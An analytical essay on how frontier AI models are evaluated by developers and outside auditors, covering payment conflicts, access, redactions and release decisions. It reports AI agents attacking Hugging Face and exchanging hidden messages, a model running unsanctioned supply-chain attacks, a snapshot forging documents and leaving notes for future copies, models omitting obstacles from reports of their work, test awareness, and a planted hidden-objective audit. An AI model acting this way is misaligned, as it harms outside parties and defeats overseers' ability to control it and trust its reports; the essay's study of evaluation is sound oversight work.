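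Individual evaluators can also have a stake, because many people with the right skills used to work for a developer and still hold its shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct holding in a company from leading its audit, and would require other team members to disclose any holdings. The shares may be hard to sell while the developer is private. A former employee with $3 million in shares might therefore contribute to one technical part of an audit but not write its conclusions.

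### Whether unpaid evaluators are independent

METR and Transluce try to avoid the main conflict of interest by taking no payment from the developers they work with, so they lose no fee if a developer stops working with them. This gives them an advantage over Accenture, but developers can still influence them in other ways.

Access is the most important of these. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could cause them to lose access to future models. For an organisation that exists to study those models, losing access could be worse than losing a fee. Its researchers might leave for a group that still had access, and its donors might follow. An evaluator could feel this pressure even if the developer made no threat.

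Developers also give evaluators free resources, such as the computing that Transluce will use at OpenAI. If an evaluation uses $2 million of computing and $500,000 of staff time, an evaluator that refuses a fee but accepts free computing still gets 80% of the cost from the developer. Free computing is less corrupting than cash because the evaluator cannot save it or spend it on salaries. But it lets the developer limit the size of the evaluation, and a small computing budget can make a capable model look weak.

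The staff Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons to reject someone, but a company could also use them to keep out a tough critic. Transluce has promised to publish OpenAI's refusals of access, but the terms it announced include no similar promise about rejected staff.

An unpaid evaluator may not have full control of its text either. Anthropic did not pay METR for its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this, so readers can allow for it, but they cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

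The best evidence that unpaid evaluators can resist this pressure is METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access that autumn, so METR evidently didn't lose its place as an evaluator over the criticism. However, Anthropic might respond differently to a finding that delayed a profitable release, and the public would not see a criticism that an evaluator had decided to leave out.

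Donors can have interests of their own. AVERI campaigns for audits, but developers do not pay it to carry them out. It had raised $7.5 million when it launched, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its funders include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links insurance to audits and would gain if more developers were audited. Employees of leading AI companies have also given money. Brundage told Fortune that these donors want more accountability, but some may also hold shares that would lose value after a damaging audit. An evaluator that relied on such donors should disclose them as carefully as it would its clients.

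### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay for its audit. They don't recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

Insurers could pay for evaluations before they cover a developer or its customers. They want accurate findings, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on claims. Brundage expects them to act quickly. But because policy limits cap its losses, an insurer has little interest in the largest disasters. It might also welcome an exaggerated finding that justified a higher premium, unless a competitor offered a lower one. And a developer with enough money can go without insurance.

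A regulator could collect fees from developers and use the money to pay evaluators, as the central fund did in Gujarat. Developers could then no longer withhold evaluators' fees. The regulator could still favour lenient evaluators if the government wanted its AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Security would also be a bigger problem than in Gujarat, where auditors sampled air and water. A developer would want to vet anyone with access to its model's weights, and each objection to an evaluator could delay the work. The regulator could let developers object on security grounds but decide itself whether each objection was sound.

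Banks, hospitals and other large customers could pay instead. They know which failures would hurt them, and a developer would find it hard to ignore its biggest clients. But many would prefer to let somebody else pay and then read the report, and those that did pay would have little reason to test for harm to people outside their business. Customers that already depended on a model might also prefer a reassuring report to an accurate one, as the experiment with rating analysts suggests.

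An industry-wide levy would spread the cost of evaluation, and no single developer could cut off funding over a report it disliked. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, about seven times what METR received in contributions in 2024. But if the developers together controlled the body that spent the money, they could choose undemanding evaluators for the whole industry. That might be worse than letting each company choose its own evaluator, since a developer could no longer stand out by hiring a strict one. An independent board would reduce this danger, and a legal duty to pay would stop developers from withdrawing after a bad report.

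These sources could also be combined. A levy might fund a basic evaluation while insurers paid for extra tests of the risks they cover. Each payer would have less influence, but they could disagree about what to test. The evaluator might then favor whichever payer seemed most likely to withdraw.

None of these changes would make a poor evaluator competent. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, makes this objection to proposals to assign rating agencies at random and pay them from the money a bond raises. He looks at S&P's ratings of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to riskier borrowers). Companies issued $509 billion of these bonds in 2006 and almost none after 2007, so S&P no longer had new business to win by rating them generously. In April 2008 it still rated a third of the bonds that analysts at the bank UBS expected to lose money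 as investment grade.

Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill because they had worked for decades in a business that did not reward it. The evidence fits his explanation, though S&P may also have been reluctant to admit its earlier mistakes. His comparison relies on UBS research that he worked on. He would make agencies earn more of their income by selling research to investors, who would stop buying if the research was poor. An AI evaluator could similarly sell reports to hospitals or banks, but those customers might take years to discover that it had missed a rare danger.

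Random assignment would need changes for AI because evaluators specialise. If experts in AI deception were assigned to test a model for biological weapons risk, their report would be independent but nearly useless. A regulator could instead draw at random from a short list of qualified evaluators for each subject. If only one team was qualified, the developer would no longer choose its evaluator, but the public would depend on that team just as much.

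Back-checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat package to adopt, because they don't require anyone to change who pays. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests behind each report, using the same model and records. The bonuses would be harder to copy. In Gujarat the back-check was a good measure of the true pollution, so it made sense to pay auditors for matching it. In AI, the first team may find a real ability that the second misses. Evaluators paid for agreement would then learn to report what they expected others to find. It would be safer to have a third team investigate the disagreements, and to pay bonuses only after that team has established which result was right.

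## What insiders and outsiders each find

A third team can settle a disagreement between two evaluators, but it helps to know beforehand what insiders and outsiders each tend to miss. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a good model for comparing the two groups. By early December, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research, Irregular and the benchmark designer ARC Prize had all tested it.

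The evaluators largely agree that Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged Astra its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra on one set of cyber scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. AISI built a well-defended simulated company network with no planted way in. Astra took control of it in every completed run, while Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

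Outsiders make mistakes too. AISI misconfigured a router, which gave the models an easier starting position than it intended. It disclosed the error and warned that it had disabled the models' safeguards and that no human defenders were watching the network. Because both models faced the same network, the result is still good evidence that Astra is better than Sol, but it is weaker evidence that Astra could break into a well-run company.

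### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra from the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The scores differ because of what Astra retains in each harness. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it saves. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses the record when a game runs long.

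These features mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI's staff had spotted the problem in July. Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled them, because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the two settings turned on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

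ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses, so the gap between the two scores reflects the setup, not who did the testing. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of score.

Which score to use depends on the decision. A hospital comparing suppliers might want every model tested in the same simple harness, while a regulator worried about dangerous abilities should want the harness that draws the strongest performance from the model. Comparing scores from the two kinds of harness is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score in that harness was 62.7%.

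### Whether Astra stays within its task

Evaluators disagree much more about how Astra behaves. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model would cheat when it could not solve a problem. The test used very hard cyber exercises, with an easier target planted nearby that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test and did not explain the difference.

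AISI ran a similar test and got a much worse result. It simulated a difficult cyber exercise in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident, and looked for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. According to the system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500.

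AISI published its own account on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the figure was by then 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Neither source explains why it was so much higher than 12%. AISI was running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs.

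| Evaluator | What it measured | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks on a planted target during hard cyber exercises | 0% | 55.4% |
| OpenAI | Serious misbehaviour in simulated work for its own staff | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Apollo Research | False data labels in a simulated research task | 0.17% | 36% |
| AISI | Supply-chain attacks outside a simulated cyber exercise | 29.2% | 6.3% |

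Astra appeared better behaved than Sol in OpenAI's tests but worse behaved in AISI's. Both results could be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI planted its target inside the exercise, while AISI's targets were on a simulated internet. Both evaluators switched off cyber safeguards, so neither measured what an ordinary customer would encounter.

Each evaluator also seems to have looked for the kind of failure it had recently seen. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face attack. AISI based its test on recent supply-chain attacks against real open-source projects. It had also just had its own accident, disclosed in August, in which agents in one of its cyber exercises took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. A model's developer may be no better than an outsider at imagining a failure it has not yet seen,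 which is a good reason to have several teams design tests separately.

The percentages also leave out useful details. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A developer could use this finding to change how its agents handle unanswered requests.

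OpenAI ran a test that outsiders could not easily repeat. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records and simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued each one. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's, although it flagged Astra more often for searching for login credentials. The test is more realistic than an invented exercise because it starts from real work. But OpenAI supplied the tasks, the simulator and the monitor, so a fault that its monitor tends to miss would not appear in either count.

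Apollo's result also favoured Astra, which falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could run large numbers of queries on only two of them. It did not regard the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often expressed awareness of being tested. Evaluation awareness and hidden behaviour can make tests by both insiders and outsiders unreliable.

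OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's unfavourable findings in its system card. It also warned that finding no attacks in its own test did not prove that Astra would respect every limit in the real world. If OpenAI had published only its own results, the public would not have learned about the supply-chain attacks until AISI's post almost four weeks later.

### Rivals, specialists and reviewers

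A rival has the skill to find a model's faults and a commercial reason to publicise them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 put up little resistance to simulated requests for help with terrorism and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in a test of whether they made false statements, and that some jailbreaks worked better on them than on OpenAI's models.

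Anthropic also judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. This finding is more credible than Anthropic's criticisms of OpenAI's models because Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate it. But a rival may not know how to get the best results from a model. Anthropic acknowledged that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks that used external tools.

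Government specialists found a fault that took an unusual mix of skills to uncover. In July 2025 the American center, CAISI, examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the specialists found two previously unknown vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers could not exploit them. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Conventional security testers might have stopped after judging the vulnerabilities unusable. OpenAI published this case as an example of successful cooperation, so it does not show how often such work finds faults.

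Outsiders can also find faults without running a test. In 2025 Anthropic had both an internal team and METR review its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Both accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments for it. METR was harsher about the February 2026 report, which relied partly on a weak survey. Anthropic's staff had the same survey and could have made the same criticism, but METR had less reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

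This kind of review works well for finding faults in the argument but less well for finding faults in the evidence, because reviewers may see only what the company gives them. If Anthropic had given a mistaken answer during METR's later sabotage review, METR might well have repeated the mistake.

### Six days inside the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's staff had an early warning of the Hugging Face attack. On 4 July 2026, the company's agents caused an outage by using an internal software store heavily. Some agents had been leaving messages for one another in the store. Staff investigated, paused some evaluations, replaced the store with a clean copy and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. By the next day agents had again found ways to exchange messages, and on 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face.

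Insiders at OpenAI had seen part of the problem and believed they had fixed it. The first public warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, not to steal answers.

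Interpreting the agents' records took both outside and inside knowledge. The records showed that the agents expected a scorer to read their work and disqualify them for cheating. The investigators believe OpenAI never set up such a check, but someone who had read only the agents' messages might have thought it existed.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they pointed out that this selection was incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, its conclusions would have been based on the smaller selection.

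Wijk and colleagues then checked how much was still missing by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board and included a little over 90% of the activity itself. Agents had also altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found no large-scale tampering but could not rule it out.

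The investigators used AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on Sol, one of the models under investigation, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of the investigators' agents left a large amount of data out of an early draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Greenblatt later admitted that he lacked "good approaches" for overseeing groups of AI agents, according to Mother Jones.

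More time would have let people check more of this work, but it would not have solved the whole problem, because most transcripts were extremely long and Sol alone produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI's employees would presumably face the same difficulty, although they had more time and could search the company's systems directly, while the outsiders had to request each dataset. The outsiders also could not question the main model involved, but OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either after the incident.

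OpenAI also limited the investigators to examining what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. They could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. A company deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would need both the outsiders' detailed account of one attack and the insiders' fuller knowledge of the pattern it belonged to.

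The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They told readers that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This statement lets readers distinguish a report with harmless cuts from one with a missing finding.

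More worryingly, they also disclosed that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour is a reason to trust them. But a reader can allow for a visible redaction much more easily than for a sentence that an evaluator softened to preserve a relationship.

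### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Real cases rarely show how many faults evaluators miss, because nobody has a complete list of the faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting a fault themselves. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Reward models can have biases that users do not share. The trained model had learned, for example, to put chocolate in recipes, even where chocolate did not belong.

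Four teams then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. They did not know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams with the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. The successful teams used several methods between them, including searching the training data and studying the model's internal activations.

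This is good evidence that deeper access can help, but the experiment was very small. Three teams using a method that works only 37% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of all succeeding. The fourth team's failure is even less informative, since a method that works 80% of the time fails one time in five. The three successful teams had both weights and training data, so their success does not show which mattered more. All four teams also knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had more reason to expect a fault than an evaluator of an ordinary model would.

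Marks and colleagues compared levels of access, not employers. An outside evaluator with the weights and training data might do as well as the developer's own staff, and an employee who could use only the public version would have the same difficulty as the fourth team.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) explain which tests each level of access allows. Black-box access is enough for red teaming or for testing a model on unfamiliar kinds of data. With some access to the model's internals, an evaluator can measure how small changes to an input affect the output, which may reveal a hidden trigger. Tracing how groups of internal components produce a particular answer requires deeper access.

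Black-box evaluation is more useful than Tlaie and Farrell suggest when they complain that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. AISI discovered Astra's supply-chain attacks by giving it a task and watching what it did, and CAISI found security flaws that OpenAI had missed. Deeper access matters most when an evaluator needs to find the cause of a behaviour, or when the behaviour might not appear in a test.

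### What developers and outsiders choose to examine

Evaluators can only find faults in the areas they examine. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compares the evidence on subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions in 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 sources of post-release evaluations. It also draws on interviews with developers.

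Outsiders examined bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Developers' reports on these social impacts were sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. But outsiders could not fill every gap, because only a developer can say with authority where it got its training data, for example, or what it paid for content moderation.

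Part of the explanation is that outsiders lack access to some information. A university researcher can ask a public model the same medical question about a man and a woman and compare the answers, but cannot see how much electricity the developer uses. Incentives also matter, since developers said in the interviews that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless these helped customers adopt the product or the law required them.

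Reuel and colleagues measured what evaluators published, which may differ from what they found. A developer might test carefully for bias and keep the results private. The survey also concerned social impacts, so it does not show who is better at detecting dangerous abilities, which developers such as OpenAI discuss at length in their system cards. And a buyer may find faults that neither group would look for, as Michigan researchers did when they ran Epic's sepsis model on local patients.

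### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is worth more when the evaluator was likely to find a serious fault and free to publish it. Suppose that *p* is the chance of a serious fault before anyone tests the model, *d* is the chance that the evaluator detects a fault if there is one, and *s* is the chance that a detected fault stays out of the public report. If evaluators never raise false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean report is faulty is:

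*p*(1 − *d*(1 − *s*)) / (*p*(1 − *d*(1 − *s*)) + 1 − *p*)

For example, if 100 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, an evaluator that detects 30% of faults and publishes all it finds will report 30 faulty models. The other 70 will get clean reports, as will the 900 sound models. A model with a clean report therefore has a 7.2% chance (70 in 970) of being faulty.

If deeper access raises the detection rate to 80%, only 20 faulty models get clean reports, and the chance falls to 2.2%. If the developer then keeps half of the detected faults out of the public reports, the evaluator still finds 80 faulty models, but the public hears about only 40. The other 60 appear clean, so the chance rises to 6.3%.

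| Faults detected | Detected faults withheld | Faulty models with clean reports | All clean reports | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |
| 30% | Half | 85 | 985 | 8.6% |
| 80% | None | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 80% | Half | 60 | 960 | 6.3% |

The detection rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for real evaluations of frontier models. The results also depend heavily on how common serious faults are to begin with. If half of all models had one, a model with a clean report from the evaluator that detects 80% of faults and publishes them all would still have a 17% chance of a serious fault.

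Readers can miss a finding because of a redaction, a choice among several reports or an evaluator's fear of losing access. If they can see that the developer removed something important, however, they won't mistake the report for a clean one. A statement about redactions, like the one in the Hugging Face report, therefore protects readers even when the details have to stay secret.

If the developer withholds every serious finding, the formula returns the original 10%, however skilled the evaluator is. The public is in this position because Transluce cannot publish its results on OpenAI's internal models. OpenAI may use those results to make the models safer, but the lack of published findings should not reassure a customer or an insurer.

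If a developer withholds 62.5% of the findings of an evaluator that detects 80% of faults, the public learns of no more faults than it would from an evaluator that detects 30% and publishes everything. In the table, raising detection from 30% to 80% lowers the remaining risk by 5 percentage points when evaluators publish everything, but by only 2.4 points when half the findings are withheld. Publishing all the findings instead of half lowers the risk by 4.1 points when evaluators detect 80% of faults, but by only 1.4 points when they detect 30%. Developers should therefore grant deep access and freedom to publish together, because each reduces risk much less without the other.

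## Whether a bad result stops a release, licence or sale

An evaluator with deep access and freedom to publish may find and publicise a serious fault, and the developer may still release the model. A finding prevents harm only if it reaches someone able and willing to hold the model back. Parties differ greatly in what they can stop.

| Who | What they can stop | What they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
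| Developer's management and board | Training, internal use, release and licensing | Use of weights that outsiders already hold |
| Licensee | Its own use of the model | Use by other customers |
| Buyer | The purchase | The seller's own use of the model, or its sale to someone else |
| Third-party evaluator | Its own cooperation | The release |
| Authority with legal powers, such as the European Commission | Availability in its territory | Use elsewhere |

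Third-party evaluators have the least power. OpenAI's November agreements with four of them, as ITPro describes them, provide for access and public reports but not for any power to delay a model. The closest any of them has to a veto is Transluce's right to raise concerns with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has said since September 2024 that this committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, but the committee is free to disagree with Transluce's findings.

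### When developers hold back their own models

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a story from the Wall Street Journal, it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

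This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, so the decision was probably embarrassing as well as costly. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. It would have lost much more by withholding a model that put it ahead of its competitors for the first time. Mint also describes the decision as rare for a major developer.

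The replacement had a similar fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For example, it might summarise someone's finances without mentioning that it could not open two of the accounts. In the statements Mint and CBS News quoted in September, Jain gave no figure for the bar that GPT-6.1 had missed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from those statements whether GPT-6.2 was clearly more honest than GPT-6.1, or whether OpenAI accepted in November something close to what it had rejected in September.

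OpenAI responded differently when its tests found a dangerous ability. It changed the terms of the release, and perhaps the date, but still released the model. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the original Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model less than four weeks later. By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that it had greatly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

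A developer may find it easier to release a model with a dangerous ability than one that behaves badly. If a model can help with hacking, the developer can train the public version to refuse such requests and give only approved users access to the full ability. The developer can't restrict a model that misreports its own work in the same way, because the fault could affect any task.

Anthropic has given itself more freedom to carry on after a bad result. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

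A serious argument for this change is that if Anthropic stopped alone and a less careful company reached the same capability a month later, the public would be no safer and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. But a company is also most tempted to release a model with weak safeguards when the race is close, and a promise that lapses then gives little protection.

Anthropic's management can still stop a model, and the company halted its cyber evaluations in July 2026 after the Hugging Face attack. But a month later, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, while OpenAI paused some of its work on models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its measures, but under the old pledge, an auditor who disagreed could have argued that the company was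 breaking its word. Now the auditor would also have to show that Anthropic had a significant lead, which Anthropic can dispute too.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot publicly or internally.

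Anthropic published this advice in the Claude 4 system card and replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It blamed the results largely on the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, a problem Anthropic had not yet fixed. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some tests used implausible details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.". Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Even so, Anthropic called the increase in such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

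While investigating the obedience problem, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only set of training examples that contained harmful instructions of this kind. It did not think this was the sole cause, and it had to change training in several ways to fix the problem. In a related test, Anthropic set up the model as the adviser in a medical app that sold sham products. Early snapshots almost always complied, but the final version did so about as rarely as previous Claude models.

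Anthropic released the final model in May under its ASL-3 Standard, a stricter set of security measures and safeguards. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version. Based on its own tests in similar scenarios, it believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

Anthropic did not ignore Apollo, since it did not release the snapshot that Apollo had warned about. But Apollo's warning may not have been what stopped that release, because Anthropic's staff already knew of the problem and might have fixed it anyway. The weak point is that Apollo did not run a second test. Anthropic knew that Apollo's scenarios had produced alarming behaviour, and running them again would have been the most direct way to check the repair. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not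 to hire Apollo again for the final evaluation, but thought companies that neither admitted such risks nor tried to reduce them were far worse.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest licensee, is unusual because it can run OpenAI's models on its own computers and put them in its own products. The two companies therefore set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to restrain both of them by reviewing powerful new models before release.

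In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released (*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, 2024). Microsoft at first denied that the test used any OpenAI model. It later said that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them afterwards.

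OpenAI's directors learned about this by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey recounts that after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had raised the test, an employee stopped a director in the hallway and mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

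The safety board had the right to refuse a launch but apparently no practical way to prevent one, since Microsoft's engineers could start the test without it. Approval afterwards could not protect the people who had already used the model. The companies could have avoided this with a technical lock, such as requiring a key from the safety board before a new model could serve customers. Even without a lock, OpenAI's directors would have learned of the test sooner if they had been notified automatically whenever a model went live.

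In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under their earlier contract, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's newer technology once OpenAI's board made that declaration, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Under the new agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

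Unlike the findings of most evaluators of AI models, the panel's finding would have had automatic consequences, but these concerned money and intellectual property. OpenAI could have released a model on the same day the panel confirmed it was AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the contract again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever its technology achieves, so they no longer depend on a panel's verdict. The two companies had created the panel's influence by contract and could remove it the same way. They would find it harder to push aside an evaluator whose powers come from a law.

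### New York City's hiring audits

A law can require an audit but attach no consequence to the auditor's findings. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

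The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If a tool recommends 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with the law and can keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might still sue under other laws.

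*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its software plays too small a part in its decisions to be covered. The paper uses the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. An employer could also withhold an embarrassing audit and hope that nobody finds out.

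That carried fairly little risk under the city's enforcement. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place.

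New York's experience is weak evidence about how frontier developers would respond to published findings, since employers mostly didn't publish any. It is much better evidence that a duty to publish needs a register of who is covered and officials who look for missing reports. Frontier developers are easier to watch than employers because there are few of them and journalists notice every major release. But when only a company's own staff use a model, outsiders may not notice that its evaluation is missing.

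### Publication or a veto

Some people think publishing a bad finding puts enough pressure on a developer. Customers can choose another model, insurers can raise their prices and employees can object. Officials can act on it too. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit comes too late to stop the release that caused the harm, but the prospect of being sued may make a company more careful with later releases.

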